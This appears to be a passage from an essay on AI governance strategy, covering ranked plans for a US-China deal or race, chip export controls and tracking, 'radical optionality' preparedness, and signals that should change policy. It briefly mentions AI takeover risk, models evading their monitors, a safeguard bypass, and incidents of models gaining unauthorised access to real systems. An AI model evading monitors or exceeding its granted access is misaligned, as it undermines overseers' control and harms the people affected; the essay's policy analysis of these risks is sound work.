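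Widening the American lead is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the United States does with it. Marsh ranks four plans. Plan A is a verified agreement with China to slow down. In Plan B, the United States builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment research, while sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate. In Plan C, a company somewhat concerned about alignment tries to do the same with little government help, and in Plan D companies simply race. Marsh thinks the risk of takeover by AI or a small group would be about half as high under Plan A as under Plan B, or lower, but considers Plan A the least likely of the four.

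A bigger lead could make Plan B safer and Plan A less likely. Suppose that a deal between China and the United States would be worth 100 in total, and a race only 60 because it might end in disaster. If the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 36 to it and 24 to China. Both would prefer to split the value of a deal equally, for 50 each. If the United States' chance rises to 80 per cent, racing is worth 48 to it and 12 to China. Both would still accept an equal split, and China would be much keener to sign.

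But suppose the larger lead also makes the race less dangerous, so that the race is worth 80 in total. Racing is now worth 64 to the United States, so it would refuse an equal split. A bigger lead may therefore produce a deal when China is the reluctant side but prevent one when the United States is. This is why Marsh is unsure whether export controls on chips do more good than harm. The controls also encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify, and give China more reason to make its own chips.

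Marsh is much more confident about chip tracking and research on verification. American intelligence agencies could begin a register of chips without China's help. Engineers could also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without this equipment, governments might have to unplug the chips to enforce a limit, and AI companies would fight hard against losing most of their revenue. The equipment would need trials in small data centres and then a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, so this work has to start well before a treaty.

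### Keeping several routes open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare before choosing a route. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. They argue that a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money.

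Their proposals include confidential reports from AI companies, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better pay for technical staff and stronger security. They also want rules that regulators can update quickly. A Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required new legislation. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying DeepSeek-R1.

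Keeping options open can also mean opposing proposals that would remove them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on American states enforcing AI laws. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have removed state rules without providing federal ones. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

Stronger governments might misuse these new abilities. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their distinction between these abilities and emergency powers is useful, because an agency that is good at testing models gains much less power over citizens than one that can commandeer AI companies. But radical optionality therefore lacks some of the powers a government would need to enforce a halt.

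Other planners have looked for policies that work in many futures. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, for example, selects twenty options for Europe because each performs well in all five of its scenarios. But a policy chosen this way may do some good in every scenario without being enough in any of them. Whistleblower protection is useful whether AI progresses slowly or quickly, but it can't stop a state from training a dangerous model.

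Groups don't all have to follow the same plan. *Components of Strategic Clarity* distinguishes strategic consensus, in which nearly everyone shares a roadmap, from strategic coherence, in which people's efforts do not catastrophically undermine one another. For example, one group can work on vaccines while another designs inspections. But a government that races for dominance while proposing a halt to its rival may convince the rival that the proposal is a trick.

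### When to commit

Governments eventually can't prepare for every route, because some options expire. An agreement to limit AI becomes harder to verify as China makes more of its own chips and the world's stock of chips grows. If inspections would take three years to set up and clear evidence of danger is likely to arrive only one year before the danger itself, governments have to start two years before they have that evidence.

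The ease of changing course matters too. The researchers who compared the three strategies think governments could move fairly easily from cooperative development to a moratorium by tightening their rules. Leaving a race for strategic advantage would be much harder, because the race would destroy trust. A moratorium could lead back to cooperative development, but if chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very suddenly once the restrictions ended. An unsure government should therefore require much stronger evidence before starting a race than before tightening a limit it can relax later.

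Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers to the public are appearing. They do not set a precise threshold, and a reader of AI Frontiers agreed with Bullock that deciding when to use an option is the harder problem. Better information may not solve this problem. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* cites research by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper, who traced 185 published test findings about named AI companies. Only one led to binding government action. That finding, a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the American government to withdraw Anthropic's model Fable for three weeks.

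Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what they will do if certain things happen. Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules. Companies would have a reason to avoid recording anything that triggered the rules, so independent testers would need access to the models, and the law should specify who has to act on their findings and by when.

### Facts that should change the choice

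The most useful facts to watch are those that would favour one route over another. A dramatic new ability may show that AI is advancing quickly without showing whether a halt, a race or better defences would be safest. The table lists examples that are more informative.

| Observation | How it should change the choice |
|---|---|
| Alignment methods repeatedly work on new generations in situations unlike their training | A long halt becomes less necessary |
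| More capable models become harder to check or evade their monitors more often | A halt becomes more urgent, and a race less attractive |
| In trials, inspectors reliably find hidden chips and forbidden training runs | An agreed halt or a treaty becomes more practical |
| Small, ordinary computers can train dangerous models | Limits on chips become less useful, and other defences more urgent |
| One country's lead grows from months to years | It can afford more caution, but a war or a seizure of power becomes a greater concern |
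| Rivals harden their projects and refuse inspections | Deterrence becomes less reliable |
| Defenders regularly deploy protection before attackers can strike | A strategy based on defence becomes more credible |
| Leaders escape the control of courts and legislatures | A centralised national project becomes more dangerous |

The evidence from 2026 makes waiting look riskier than it did a few years ago. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace suggests that less time may be left, and incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems are evidence against the view that alignment is easy. Under the three-strategy comparison, this makes it more likely that the main choice is between a moratorium and a race for strategic advantage. Because a race risks war and tyranny, a moratorium is the better option if it can be enforced, but nobody has yet shown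 that it can. Trials of inspection methods would therefore be especially valuable now. If inspectors kept missing hidden chips, governments would learn not to rely entirely on a moratorium, and if the methods worked, rival states would have one less reason to reject one.
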